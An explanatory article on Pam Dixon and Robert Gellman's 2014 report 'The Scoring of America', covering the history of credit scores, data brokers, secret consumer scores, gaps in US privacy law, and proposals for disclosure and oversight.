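# "The Scoring of America" (2014): Pam Dixon and Robert Gellman's report on secret consumer scores

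## From the secret credit score to the consumer score, 1941 to 2013

Pam Dixon and Robert Gellman's *The Scoring of America* (2014) is a 90-page report on the numbers that American companies and government agencies compute to predict how people will behave, including whether they will commit fraud, fall ill, spend money or take their business elsewhere. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group that Dixon founded in 2003, published it on April 2, 2014. Dixon and Gellman called these numbers "consumer scores", a term the World Privacy Forum says it coined, in *Scoring of America report in NYT, White House report*. They catalogued dozens of them when few people outside the industry had heard of any score except the credit score. In 2022 the GAO, Congress's audit office, published its own study of consumer scores, including how hospitals use them to triage patients and colleges use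 them to estimate whether an applicant will enrol.

Dixon had worked on privacy since 1998 and was best known for a 2006 report on medical identity theft. Gellman, a privacy consultant in Washington, had written at length on health records and on the history of privacy principles. Together they had written a reference book, *Online Privacy*.

Dixon and Gellman base their case for regulating consumer scores on the precedent of the credit score, which lenders kept secret from borrowers for decades until legislators forced its disclosure.

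### How a scorecard works

A credit score is a number that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. It is computed from the person's file at a credit bureau, which lists their loans and cards, the balances and any late payments. To build a scoring model, a statistician takes several thousand past borrowers, splits them into those who repaid and those who did not, and looks for the facts that best separate the two groups. The statistician assigns each fact points according to how well it separates them. A new applicant's score is the sum of their points.

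An invented scorecard with three factors might look like this:

| Factor | Applicant's record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | None / one / two or more | 80 / 45 / 10 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Under 30% / 30–70% / over 70% | 60 / 40 / 15 |
| Age of oldest account | Under 2 years / 2–10 years / over 10 years | 15 / 30 / 45 |

Suppose the lender approves anyone with at least 120 points. Applicant A has missed no payments, uses half of the credit limit and opened a first account four years ago. That makes 80 + 40 + 30 = 150 points, so the lender approves. Applicant B has missed one payment, uses 85% of the limit and opened a first account twelve years ago. That makes 45 + 15 + 45 = 105 points, so the lender refuses.

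The points represent the odds of repayment, and model builders usually set the scale so that a fixed number of points doubles those odds. If 20 points double the odds here, and ten borrowers repay for each one who defaults at a score of 120, the odds at a score *s* are 10 × 2^((*s* − 120)/20) to 1. Applicant A's odds are about 28 to 1 and Applicant B's about 6 to 1. The lender therefore turns away everyone with B's score, though about six in seven would have repaid. That may be sound business, since one default can wipe out the profit on many good loans, but it is hard on those who would have repaid, who cannot contest the result unless they know what went into it.

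The best-known American credit score comes from FICO, formerly named Fair Isaac, and runs from 300 to 850. FICO does not publish the points it assigns, but it publishes rough weights for five groups of factors: payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and mix of credit types (10%).

### How the credit score became public

Lenders kept files on borrowers long before they used scores. In an article on the history of credit scoring, the sociologist Barbara Kiviat (2019) traces the first American consumer credit bureaus to East Coast businessmen of the late nineteenth century. For decades, loan officers read the file and made a judgement. In 1941 the economist David Durand, working for the National Bureau of Economic Research, compared about 7,200 good and bad instalment loans from 37 lenders and worked out a points formula to tell them apart.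 Applicants earned points for years in the same job, years at the same address and a bank account. Women earned extra points because they had repaid more reliably in Durand's sample.

The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac built a company on the idea. "The Scoring of America" dates the company to 1950, but the company's own history gives 1956. It sold its first scorecard in 1958 and for years built scorecards for one lender at a time. In 1989 it released a general-purpose score that any lender could buy from a credit bureau along with the credit report.

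Borrowers did not see their scores. From the mid-1970s, lenders had to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal, but not the score itself. In May 1990 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, indicated in an official commentary that consumers had no right to see their risk scores, as Dixon (2013) recounts in her written testimony, *What Information Do Data Brokers Have on Consumers*. In 1996 Congress wrote a broad exemption from disclosure into the statute, covering credit scores and "any other risk scores or predictors".

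The use of credit scores in mortgage lending ended their secrecy. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, endorsed the use of scores in mortgage decisions. Dixon writes that many people then heard of the credit score for the first time, mostly when a lender was turning them down. Early in 2000 the online lender E-Loan began showing visitors their scores on its website, but it lost its supply of scores after about six weeks. The same year, California's legislature passed SB 1607, which required credit bureaus and mortgage lenders to show Californians their scores and the main reasons for them.

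Congress followed in 2003 by amending the federal credit reporting law. Since December 2004, credit bureaus have had to disclose a person's credit score on request, along with the range of possible scores, the date of the score and the key factors that lowered it. They could charge a fee for this. Lenders did not have to send the score free to applicants they had refused because of it until 2011.

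Fair Isaac had resisted, arguing that people who knew how the score worked would manipulate it to look safer without being safer, and that the score would then stop predicting risk. The argument had some merit. By 2007 credit-repair firms were selling their clients places as "authorised users" on strangers' well-kept credit cards, which raised the clients' scores, and Fair Isaac had to redesign its model to reduce the effect. But lenders kept buying the score. Its two most heavily weighted groups of factors are also hard to fake, because a borrower improves them mainly by paying on time and owing less, which lenders want anyway.

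So the precedent supports the claim that a scoring business can survive disclosure, but the disclosure was limited. Legislators gave consumers access to the number and the reasons for it, while Fair Isaac kept the formula. Dixon and Gellman accept this limit, and ask for the factors in a score but not necessarily the weights. The 2003 amendment also covers only scores that lenders use to predict credit behaviour, and the 1996 exemption still applies to the rest. Placing another kind of score under the same law would therefore not, on its own, let anyone see it. Dixon and Gellman write that consumer scores are now where credit scores were in the 1950s. That is about right as a description of secrecy, but the country had no credit reporting law in the 1950s.

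### Two laws and eight principles

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 was the first federal law to regulate consumer reporting. It applies to "consumer reporting agencies", companies that assemble information about people and sell it for decisions on credit, insurance, employment and the like. It also binds the businesses that supply the information and those that use the reports. An agency may sell a report only for purposes the Act permits. It must let people see their files, and it must investigate entries they dispute and follow reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate. A business that refuses someone because of a report has to say so and name the agency that sold it. By 2005, lenders and others were adding over two billion items a month to credit files, and the bureaus were issuing more than three million reports a day (Hunt, 2005, *A Century of Consumer Credit Reporting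 in America*).

Whether the Act applies depends mostly on what the information is used for. A company that sells facts about people to advertisers usually falls outside it, even when a credit bureau holds similar facts. Information from the credit file itself is an exception. In 2000 the FTC ordered Trans Union, one of the three large bureaus, to stop selling marketing lists drawn from credit data, ruling that the lists were themselves consumer reports. The order gave anyone who wanted to sell advertisers something like a credit score good reason to build it from other data.

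The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which Congress widened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. Durand's bonus for women would be illegal under it. A statistically sound scorecard may still use age, provided that old age never counts against an applicant. The Act does not cover a retailer choosing whom to send a discount, or a hospital ranking its patients, although other civil rights laws may.

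Dixon and Gellman measure scoring against a broader standard as well, the Fair Information Practices. An American government committee set out the first version in 1973, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development issued the usual list of eight in 1980:

- **Collection limitation:** collect personal data lawfully, fairly and within limits.
- **Data quality:** keep the data relevant, accurate, complete and up to date.
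- **Purpose specification:** state the purpose at the time of collection.
- **Use limitation:** do not use the data for something else without consent or legal authority.
- **Security safeguards:** protect the data against loss and misuse.
- **Openness:** do not hide the existence of the data or the practices around it.
- **Individual participation:** let people see and challenge data about themselves.
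- **Accountability:** make someone answerable for following the other seven.

The FCRA puts most of these into practice for credit reports. No general federal law imposed them on private companies in 2014.

### Data brokers and the hearing of December 2013

Merchants traded customer lists long before computers. In Senate testimony, the communication scholar Joseph Turow (2013) asked what had changed after a century of such lists. The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *What Information Do Data Brokers Have on Consumers* (2015), includes a staff report that describes the changes. Marketers began guessing people's tastes from their ZIP codes soon after the codes were introduced in 1963. In 1974 the social scientist Jonathan Robbin combined ZIP codes with census data and consumer surveys to make PRIZM, a tool for targeting direct mail. By 2013 data brokers could add shop purchases,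 online surveys, public records and social media. They knew whether someone had bought a particular shampoo in the past six months, or might be suffering from depression.

The data brokers sold the results as ready-made groups of people, with names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". The committee's staff had questioned nine companies. Three of the largest, Acxiom, Experian and Epsilon, would not say exactly where their data came from or who bought it. The chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, put the industry's revenue for 2012 at $156 billion. That is probably far too high for data brokers alone, since the same figure appears in a trade association's study as an estimate for all data-driven marketing.

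Dixon testified to senators on December 18, 2013. She showed them lists of police officers' home addresses, people with HIV, old people with dementia and "rape sufferers". The last drew the most attention. Dixon said it had recently been sold, which went beyond her evidence. The broker, Medbase200, had advertised the list at $79 per thousand names, but its parent company's president denied ever having sold such a list and took the page down the same day, according to McGruber's *Data Broker Medbase200 Sold Lists of Rape & Domestic Violence Victims*, a Slashdot post that summarises a Wall Street Journal interview. Brokers did trade in lists of sick people, though. California's privacy regulator has since fined a Texas broker that resold the contact details of people with Alzheimer's disease without registering in the state, as The Record reported in *CPPA fines data broker selling lists of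 Alzheimer's patients*.

Getting off a list was difficult. The World Privacy Forum had compiled 352 consumer data broker sites and lists, an estimated tenth of the industry, and found that 128 offered some way to opt out. One site charged $1,799 to opt out, and another reserved the right to publish the request. Dixon knew of no way to opt out of a score.

Dixon's main example of scoring was the modelled credit score, which imitates a credit score without using anything from the credit file. Experian's ChoiceScore used demographic, behavioural and neighbourhood data to estimate the risk that a person would not pay, and Experian sold it to marketers looking for "under-banked" customers. Another seller, DMDatabases, told marketers on its website that more than 90% of offers could not lawfully use real credit scores, and presented its modelled score as a welcome alternative. Dixon asked why a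 score that predicts as well as a credit score should be exempt from the law that governs credit scores.

Tony Hadley of Experian replied that 45 to 50 million Americans had too thin a credit file, or none, and that banks used ChoiceScore to find these people and invite them to apply. Banks decided on the applications later, under the FCRA. Hadley refused to name the buyers but described them as banks and other financial companies. But according to a footnote in Dixon's testimony, a list broker's sales sheet for people selected by ChoiceScore listed two purchasers, one of them apparently a retailer of food gifts.

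Dixon and Hadley disagreed most sharply about what happens after a score is sold. Dixon said that no law stopped an employer or insurer from using these scores to decide on a job or a rate. Hadley answered that any such use would fall under the FCRA and that Experian's contracts forbade it. Hadley had the stronger legal argument, since in 2012 the FTC had obtained an $800,000 penalty from Spokeo, a data broker that marketed its profiles to recruiters while disclaiming any connection with the FCRA. But Dixon had a point about what happens in practice. FTC staff posing as customers had found ten brokers apparently willing to sell data for such decisions, and a rejected applicant who has never heard of a score cannot complain about it.

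Dixon asked Congress and the regulators for a good deal:

- a public register of all data brokers, and one central place to opt out of them;
- a right for people to see which lists they are on;
- an end to lists that endanger people's safety;
- no secret scores, with every factor published though not its weight;
- an extension of the FCRA to modelled credit scores and to newer kinds of gatekeeping, such as identity and fraud checks;
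- penalties for violations, and a right for individuals to sue.

In the weeks that followed, Rockefeller wrote to six companies to ask who was buying lists of vulnerable people. Two of the companies had featured in testimony at the hearing. Acxiom, Experian and Epsilon had still not answered that question, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller Presses Data Brokers for Details on Vulnerability-Based Marketing Tools*. The FTC had scheduled a public seminar on the new scores for March 2014, and Dixon and Gellman published their report two weeks after it.

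## What the report found: the scores, their ingredients and the gaps in the law

Dixon and Gellman define a consumer score as a number, range, label or yes-or-no result that a statistical model gives a person or household to predict what they will do. A business or agency then uses it to rank people or decide how to treat them. The definition excludes exam results and clinical scores that doctors use only for treatment, such as the Apgar score for newborns. Because the definition depends on use, a measure of frailty counts as a consumer score when an insurer uses it to forecast an old person's costs, but not when a doctor uses it to plan their care.

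The term "consumer score" is broad, covering both scores that decide who gets a coupon and scores that decide who gets a job. Dixon and Gellman acknowledge that the stakes differ, but the shared name makes it easy to become alarmed about one because of the other.

Dixon and Gellman gathered their material between 2007 and 2014 from interviews, a literature search and data brokers' sales sheets. They had found fewer than 25 scores in 2007, but by 2014 they put the number in the hundreds.

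A sales sheet is good evidence that a company offered a product under a certain name and for a certain purpose, but poor evidence of how many people the score covers, how often it is right, or whether anyone bought it. The count may also have risen from 25 to hundreds partly because Dixon and Gellman had seven years to learn where to look, and because one company can sell much the same model under several names. Scoring almost certainly grew in those years, but nobody had a register of scores from which to work out how fast.

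### From shopping records to a score

Modellers build consumer scores by the same basic method as credit scorecards, but with far more data. They turn purchase records, public records, survey answers and census figures into factors. For example, a few years of catalogue orders might become a yes-or-no factor for whether someone buys sports goods by mail. Software then selects factors and weights them. Finally, modellers should validate the score by testing it on people whose data they didn't use to build it.

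Dixon and Gellman's most detailed example is a test in which a large health insurer searched about 1,500 household factors, mostly consumer data from outside the company, for ones that predicted health risk. Age, sex, smoking and the amount of past hospital claims were unsurprising predictors. Ethnicity and region also helped predict risk, as did how often people bought clothes, how much prime-time television they watched, and whether they ordered women's clothing or sports goods by mail.

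The test is decent evidence that shopping habits carry some information about health, but weaker evidence that an insurer could do without medical records, because age and past hospital bills predict a good deal on their own and an insurer already has both. In *You are what you eat*, a paper for the actuarial consultancy Milliman, Stehno and Johns (2006) had already proposed using marketing data to identify individuals' health risks. They reasoned that lifestyle-related diseases accounted for 75% of American medical spending, and that consumer data reflect how people live.

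With so many factors, some will look useful by luck. Suppose that none of the 1,500 had any connection with health, and the analysts kept those that passed a statistical test with a 5% rate of false alarms. They would keep about 75. A model built on those 75 would fit its own sample well but predict poorly for other people, which statisticians call overfitting. Validation on a fresh group of members would catch most of these false matches, since only about four of the 75 would pass again. A buyer can ask to see such results before paying for a score, but the people being scored cannot.

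Dixon and Gellman also distinguish between data that are intrinsic to a score's purpose and data that are extrinsic to it. Late loan payments are intrinsic to a credit score because they are instances of the behaviour it predicts. Television habits are extrinsic to a health score because, although they may correlate with illness, the connection is indirect and can weaken when habits change. A person who hears that missed payments lowered a credit score knows what to do about it, but a person marked down for buying mail-order clothing would not know how to respond.

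The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic data is useful, but it isn't enough to determine which data a modeller may use. Durand's 1941 formula gave points for years at the same address, which helped to predict repayment despite being extrinsic to it. Extrinsic data can also help people who have no intrinsic data yet, as Experian argued for people without credit files. The case against extrinsic data is strongest when a factor is a proxy for something the scorer may not use openly, or when an important decision depends on the score and the person has no chance to explain.

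One factor in the insurer's health model was another score, Acxiom's consumer prominence indicator, which estimates how large a footprint a person leaves in the marketplace. An error in that score passes into the health score. To correct it, a person would have to discover both scores and persuade two companies, neither of which has to respond.

Dixon and Gellman credit the makers of a score called Risk IQ with leaving out the traits that the ECOA protects. This prevents the crudest kind of discrimination, but a model with no data on race can still use postcodes as a proxy for it. Checking for this requires comparing the scores of different racial groups, which takes data on race or at least a good estimate of it.

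### The catalogue

The table gives a sample from the fields that the catalogue covers, as they stood in 2014.

| Score | Maker | What it predicts | Range | Could the person see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit score | FICO | Failure to repay a loan | 300–850 | Yes, usually for a fee |
| Profitability Score | Experian | Whether a household will be profitable and pay its debts | 1–13 | No |
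| Median Equivalency Score | Experian | Credit trouble in a ZIP+4 area | 360–840 | No |
| Falcon | FICO | Whether a card payment is fraudulent | 1–999 | No |
| ID Score | ID Analytics | Whether someone is misusing an identity | 1–999 | Yes, in a consumer version |
| Medication Adherence Score | FICO | Whether a patient will take prescribed drugs | 1–500 | No |
| Individual health risk score | Health insurers, under federal rules | Cost of a person's care | No fixed range | No routine way |
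| Klout score | Klout | Influence on social media | 1–100 | Yes, and so could others |
| Tax return score | Internal Revenue Service | Whether an audit would change the tax due | Secret | No |

Many other scores dealt with ordinary commerce. In a digest of the catalogue, the trade newspaper American Banker listed churn scores, which predict whether a customer is about to leave, and the Job Security Score, which Scorelogix sold to banks as a way to reduce credit losses. It also listed collection scores, which debt collectors use to decide whom to pursue first. Fair Isaac advertised that its version typically improved collections by 15% to 20%.

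Collection scores show that secrecy and lack of regulation are separate problems. Dixon and Gellman thought the FCRA probably covered these scores, which would give people a right to see them, but they could not establish whether anyone had ever seen one. No law gave customers a right to see churn scores. The harm from these is usually small, although a company could use one to save its discounts for customers who seem likely to leave and charge loyal customers more.

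Nearly all the scores people could see were either opened to them by law or created by companies for public view. Klout's, for example, was public because its business depended on people caring about their number. Fraud scores need some secrecy, because a thief who could watch a score change would learn which purchases triggered it. That risk is a reason to withhold the score for a particular payment, but it does little to justify hiding the fact that payments are scored.

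### How a score stays outside the law

The FCRA protects "consumers", which it defines as individuals, but Experian's Profitability Score, which runs from 1 to 13, describes a household. Experian sold it to marketers who wanted profitable households that would pay what they owed. A retired teacher who has never missed a payment would get the same score as a nephew who lives with her and has three unpaid credit cards. According to American Banker, Dixon and Gellman feared that such scores could serve as "unregulated proxies for credit risk".

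Experian built the Median Equivalency Score by summarising data from credit files, which the FCRA protects, for each ZIP+4 code, an area that may be one side of a street or a single block of flats. The score ranges from 360 to 840 and looks much like a credit score. As a simplified example, suppose nine people on a street have credit scores of 520, 560, 590, 610, 640, 700, 740, 790 and 810. The median is 640, so a marketer who buys the neighbourhood score sees 640 for all nine. The person with 810 may miss a good card offer, and the person with 520 may receive an offer that the lender will later refuse to honour.

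The legal argument for such scores depends on no individual's credit report changing hands. The Trans Union ruling concerned lists drawn from individual files, and averaging over a few neighbours removes the individual while keeping much of the information. Where streets are racially segregated, a neighbourhood score also indicates race fairly well. The law bars lenders from refusing applicants because they live in a black neighbourhood, but people who never receive an offer have no refusal to challenge.

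The gap is probably narrower than it first appears, because Hadley's point at the Senate hearing applies here too. A lender that used such a score to decide on a named applicant could well bring it under the FCRA. Dixon and Gellman documented that Experian sold the scores and what it said they were for, but they inferred that buyers might use them for other purposes.

In their next example, a mobile phone company checks an applicant's credit score and refuses a contract. The FCRA governs the check, but the refusal becomes a separate fact about the applicant. Dixon and Gellman found a broker's list called "Cell Phone Turndowns", made up of people phone companies had refused. Anyone who buys the list learns, without seeing a credit report, that the people on it probably have poor credit. A seller of prepaid phones could use it to find customers, and so could a seller of very expensive loans.

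Whether such a list is lawful depends on where the names come from. The FCRA exempts a company's report of its own dealings with a customer, and a phone company could describe a refusal as one of those dealings. If the broker took the names from credit bureau data, the Trans Union ruling would support the argument that the list is unlawful. People on the list cannot find out where the broker got their names. Dixon and Gellman had also found a problem that the usual remedies don't fix. Correcting a person's credit file would not remove their name from the list, even if the bureau's mistake had caused the refusal.

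The third case is a health score. FICO launched its Medication Adherence Score on June 23, 2011, to predict whether patients would take their prescribed drugs. It ran from 1 to 500. A score of 400 or more meant a patient would probably keep to the prescription, while patients at 200 or below might need reminder calls or emails, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs predict medication adherence with patient scores*. To build it, FICO studied the records of patients who had and had not refilled their prescriptions, and looked for facts about them that were available elsewhere. Fox Business' *New Medical FICO Score Sparks Controversy, Questions* lists age, sex, family size and the likelihood of owning a car. FICO said it needed only a patient's name and address, and could find the rest in publicly available sources.

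The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health insurers, pharmacies, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors who handle records for them. It does not bind everyone who knows or guesses something about a person's health. If FICO could predict a patient's behaviour from a name, an address and public data, it would not need medical records, and Dixon and Gellman concluded that the score might fall outside HIPAA.

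Whether HIPAA applies depends largely on who buys the score. In its launch statement, FICO named doctors, health care organisations, pharmacy benefit managers and pharmaceutical marketers among the intended users. When a hospital sends FICO a list of its patients, the list is health information, and HIPAA protects it both at FICO and when FICO sends it back. But a drug company's marketing department that already has a mailing list could score the names on it without HIPAA applying to anyone.

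FICO may also have needed more than a name and address to score a patient. INFORMS (2012), the American society for operations research, published an account in which FICO combined personal factors, such as marital status and time at the current address, with data on the patient's region and disease. If FICO had to know a patient's disease to calculate the score, that information quite likely came from a doctor or insurer bound by HIPAA. If FICO used disease data only to build the model, the gap in HIPAA's coverage remains.

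Basic facts about the score varied from one account to the next. Fox Business reported a sample of several million patients. A New York Times article quoted by Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, put the sample at nearly 600,000, all with diabetes, heart disease or asthma, and said the scale started at 0. Dixon and Gellman wrongly state that two to three million patients had been scored. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company forecast at the launch that it would sell that many scores by the end of 2011.

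A low adherence score might lead only to a phone call to the patient. Hospitals that bought consumer data also said they were using it to help patients. Michael Dulin of Carolinas HealthCare System, which used such data to find high-risk patients, told Dataconomy (2014) that companies already used the data to sell people things that might not be good for them, and that "we are looking to apply this for something good". The system's contract with its data provider let doctors share the risk assessments, and Dulin hoped to give them more detail on their patients' spending. His point about marketers is fair, but a doctor could learn about a patient's drinking from shopping records without the patient having chosen to disclose it.

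### The Affordable Care Act score

The health score in the report that covered the most people came from the government. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 stopped insurers in the individual and small-group markets from charging sick people more. That left insurers with many sick customers at a disadvantage and gave every insurer a reason to attract healthy ones. The Act therefore moves money between insurers, based on an estimate of what each person's care will cost. Dixon and Gellman trace the resulting individual health risk score to a March 2012 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services, *Standards Related to Reinsurance, Risk Corridors and Risk Adjustment*.

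The score is the sum of values assigned to a person's characteristics, as in a credit scorecard. With invented numbers, a woman of 50 might get 0.3 for her age and sex and 0.9 for a chronic illness, for a total of 1.2. Suppose an insurer's customers average 1.2, the state's market averages 1.0, and the insurers are otherwise alike. For each customer, the insurer should receive 20% of the average premium after the formula deducts 14% for administrative costs that do not vary with claims. An average premium of $500 a month becomes $430 after the deduction, so insurers with healthier customers pay this insurer $86 a month for each of its customers.

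A score that sums up how ill someone is would interest life insurers and employers, so Dixon and Gellman had reason to list it. But its immediate effect on the person is mild and probably helpful, because the health insurer is not allowed to raise their premium on the basis of the score and has less reason to avoid them. The score is also far more open than the commercial ones. *2026 Benefit Year Final HHS Risk Adjustment Model Coefficients* (2025), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs the programme, gives the weight of every factor: age and sex, groups of diagnoses, groups of prescription drugs and various combinations of these. A patient who knew which diagnoses and drugs the insurer had recorded could work out their own score by hand.

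Dixon and Gellman incorrectly predicted that the government would phase the score out by 2018. They may have confused risk adjustment, which Congress made permanent, with two temporary programmes that the same 2012 rule covered, which applied only from 2014 to 2016. CMS's *Summary Report on Individual and Small Group Market Risk Adjustment Transfers* (2026) counts 557 insurers in the risk adjustment programme for 2025. Transfers came to about 9% of premiums. In the main individual market, 23.4% of customers had at least one of the conditions that the model counts. CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026) sets the programme's terms for 2027.

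## The harms it described, the rules it proposed and the first replies, 2014 to 2016

Dixon and Gellman objected to secret scoring, not to scoring itself. In an op-ed for the FTC's seminar, Dixon called the ranking of people "as old as time itself". They argued that people can't correct a score they have never heard of, and that errors are likely to get in and stay in because nobody outside the company checks the data. They also argued that hidden factors can bring back the discrimination that lending law forbids. In their view, victims of identity theft fare worst, because a thief's bills and addresses end up in their records. They considered consent nominal, because people agree to a shop's terms, not to a score that another company later builds from their purchases.

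### From secrecy to harm

The claim that the scores are secret is the best documented of these. For *Big Data*, a National Consumer Law Center report, Yu, McLaughlin and Levy (2014) had 15 employees of the legal advocacy group request or buy their own files from four data brokers. One broker, eBureau, sold its clients a credit risk score. It asked for a copy of a Social Security card or a tax form, then sent nine fields, including name, address, income and education, but not the score.

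The best figures on errors come from credit reports. A 2013 FTC study found that one in five consumers had an error in at least one of their three credit reports, and one in twenty had an error serious enough to get them worse loan terms. Dixon and Gellman reasoned that companies not covered by the FCRA, which had no legal duty of accuracy, would probably make more errors.

The check by Yu and colleagues gives this some support. eBureau had the wrong income for seven of the 15 volunteers, nearly doubling one salary and halving another, and the wrong education for 11. Intelius, which sells background reports, had a wrong address for 12 of the 14 people it could find. ID Analytics, the maker of the ID Score, did far better. Its files had a wrong address for two people, a wrong age for one and few other errors. But 15 colleagues at one advocacy group are a small and unusual sample, and the worst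 results came from companies that mainly help customers look people up.

Not every error in a file matters to a score. By the FTC's figures, about three in four people with an error in a credit report would probably have got the same loan terms without it. Nobody had a comparable figure for consumer scores.

The discrimination claim rested on a plausible mechanism but little measurement. Yu and colleagues point out that people of different races use the internet differently, so online behaviour, like a postcode, can serve as a proxy for race. The law professor Frank Pasquale gave another example of one kind of data standing in for another in the Los Angeles Times' *Data compilers’ secret scores have consumers pegged* (2014). A data analyst had told him that, with enough driving records matched to credit scores, "you wouldn't need the credit scores".

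The closest thing to evidence of unequal treatment was a 2012 Wall Street Journal investigation that found retailers offering bigger discounts to shoppers in richer areas. The White House (2014) noted in a review of big data that weaker competition in some neighbourhoods might explain the difference. The retailers also based the discounts on location, not on a consumer score.

Dixon and Gellman had a good hypothesis that identity scores could harm identity theft victims, but almost no data. Identity scoring checks for inconsistencies, and someone who has recently changed their name or address looks much like an impostor. Dixon said in March 2014 that theft victims and newlyweds could get very low scores and struggle to open a bank account. Dixon and Gellman called the subject under-researched and asked the FTC to study it.

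The evidence on consent is indirect. The White House reported that advertisers had displayed an opt-out icon billions of times, but only a tiny fraction of people used or understood it. That may mean the tools are too awkward, or most people do not much mind personalised advertisements. Most consumer scores came without even an opt-out icon, so calling the consent nominal seems fair. But requiring real consent would not suit every score, since thieves would opt out of fraud scores.

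### What "85% accurate" means for honest buyers

Dixon and Gellman quote figures of 85% "accuracy" and 4% false positives for fraud scoring. Suppose that 85% is the share of frauds the score catches, that 4% is the share of honest transactions it flags, and that 1,000 of 100,000 transactions are fraudulent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 3,960 | 95,040 | 99,000 |
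| Total | 4,810 | 95,190 | 100,000 |

Of the 4,810 flags, 3,960 are on honest buyers, so about 82% are wrong. Honest transactions outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, so flagging 4% of the honest ones produces more flags than catching 85% of the frauds. If only one transaction in 1,000 were fraudulent, about 98% of the flags would be wrong.

The result depends on what the 85% and the 4% measure. The 85% cannot be the share of all transactions that the score classifies correctly, because the honest transactions that pass already make up 95% of the total. The 4% is less certain. It could be the share of flags that are wrong, in which case catching 850 frauds would inconvenience only about 35 honest buyers instead of 3,960. A bank can ask the seller what the 4% measures before buying the score.

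Even on the worse reading, the score is useful. About 18% of flagged transactions are fraudulent, compared with 1% of all transactions. That easily justifies texting the buyer to confirm the purchase, but it is a poor reason to refuse someone an account.

### The rules Dixon and Gellman proposed

Dixon had already asked the Senate to end secret scores. The report worked this up into a set of rules:

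- Companies must publish each score's name, purpose, scale and factors, and say where the data come from.
- People can see their scores free of charge, and ask for corrections to the scores and the data behind them.
- Anyone who uses a score against a person in credit, insurance, employment or another significant opportunity must tell that person.
- Makers and users must be able to show that a score does not support unlawful discrimination.
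- The FTC must set up a compulsory public registry of scores.
- Governments may use only fully transparent scores, after public hearings and debate.
- The FTC should investigate health data in scoring, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, should examine scores used for eligibility decisions, including identity and fraud checks.

Dixon and Gellman argued that access had to be free because there were so many scores. Even at a dollar each, they wrote, a family could spend hundreds of dollars looking at its own.

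These rules require accurate data but set no test of whether a score predicts anything. Yu and colleagues wanted a stricter standard, taken from the regulation that implements the ECOA. That regulation defines a sound credit scoring system as one that its makers build from a proper sample of applicants, validate by accepted statistical methods and re-check from time to time. The definition mainly governs when lenders may take age or public assistance into account, but Yu and colleagues wanted the CFPB to apply it to scoring for every financial product it regulates.

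Dixon and Gellman were hardest on governments because, they argued, a government has no commercial interest in its methods. The rule fits well with a case in the White House review, in which Chicago police had listed about 400 people they thought likely to be involved in violent crime. It fits the Internal Revenue Service's secret audit score less well, because taxpayers who knew the formula could adjust a false return until it looked ordinary.

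Dixon and Gellman proposed that companies disclose the factors in their scores but be allowed to keep the weights secret, the same compromise Dixon had put to the Senate. This would require more disclosure than FICO makes, since FICO publishes only broad groups of factors.

For newer scores, the list of factors may be the valuable part. An insurer that has narrowed 1,500 household factors to 30 useful ones has done much of the expensive work. A rival with that list, similar consumer data and its own claims records could estimate the weights itself.

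Free access makes the weights harder to protect as well. Take a simple score that adds up *k* numerical factors, each multiplied by its weight:

*score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ*

The formula has *k* + 1 unknown numbers, *w₀* to *wₖ*. Anyone who collects the exact scores and factor values of *k* + 1 people whose records differ enough can solve for every unknown. For a score with 30 factors, that takes 31 volunteers. Rounded scores and more complicated models would require more people, but a competitor or a consumer group could probably find several hundred. So if every factor is public and people can see their scores and the data behind them, the weights of a simple score will not stay secret for long.

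A complete list of factors might also do little to help consumers. Yu and colleagues doubted that consumers could make sense of files this large. The short list of key factors that comes with a credit score discloses less but is more useful to someone who wants to raise their score.

In their law review article *The Scored Society*, Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale (2014) dealt with trade secrets differently. They proposed due process for automated predictions. FTC specialists would examine a scoring system's data, source code and programmers' notes, and test the system for bias. People would be notified of harmful scores and have a chance to challenge them. They might also be able to see how hypothetical changes would affect a score.

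Inspectors can keep a company's secrets, so the company could hardly cite secrecy as a reason to refuse them. They can also compare thousands of people at once, whereas someone looking at their own score cannot tell whether it is part of a racial pattern. Citron and Pasquale therefore had the better plan for addressing discrimination, though it depends on a regulator with enough money and skill to carry it out. A public registry depends less on the regulator because journalists and researchers can use it too.

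### What the industry said

The industry had presented much of its case before the report came out. At the FTC's seminar on March 19, 2014, Dixon shared a panel with Rachel Thomas of the Direct Marketing Association and Stuart Pratt of the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents companies that supply data for managing risk. The FTC's *Spring Privacy Series Alternative Scoring Products* (2014) lists the questions on which the agency wanted public comments, including whether it should treat some of these scores as eligibility decisions under the FCRA.

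Thomas told the Los Angeles Times that the worst outcome of a wrong marketing prediction is that "the consumer gets an offer for something they're not interested in". That leaves out the offers that people never receive. Consumer advocates at the seminar argued that people may assume the offers they see are the only ones available, according to *FTC Highlights Alternative Scoring Products in Privacy Seminar*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. Someone who could have had an ordinary credit card may settle for an expensive one.

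But Dixon and Thomas were partly talking about different things. Dixon said at the seminar that advertisements worried her less than the use of marketing data in eligibility decisions, according to the FTC's live record of the event, *Alternative Scoring Products Tweets* (2014). Thomas's assurance covered only marketing, and it relied on the industry's efforts to keep the data from being used for anything else.

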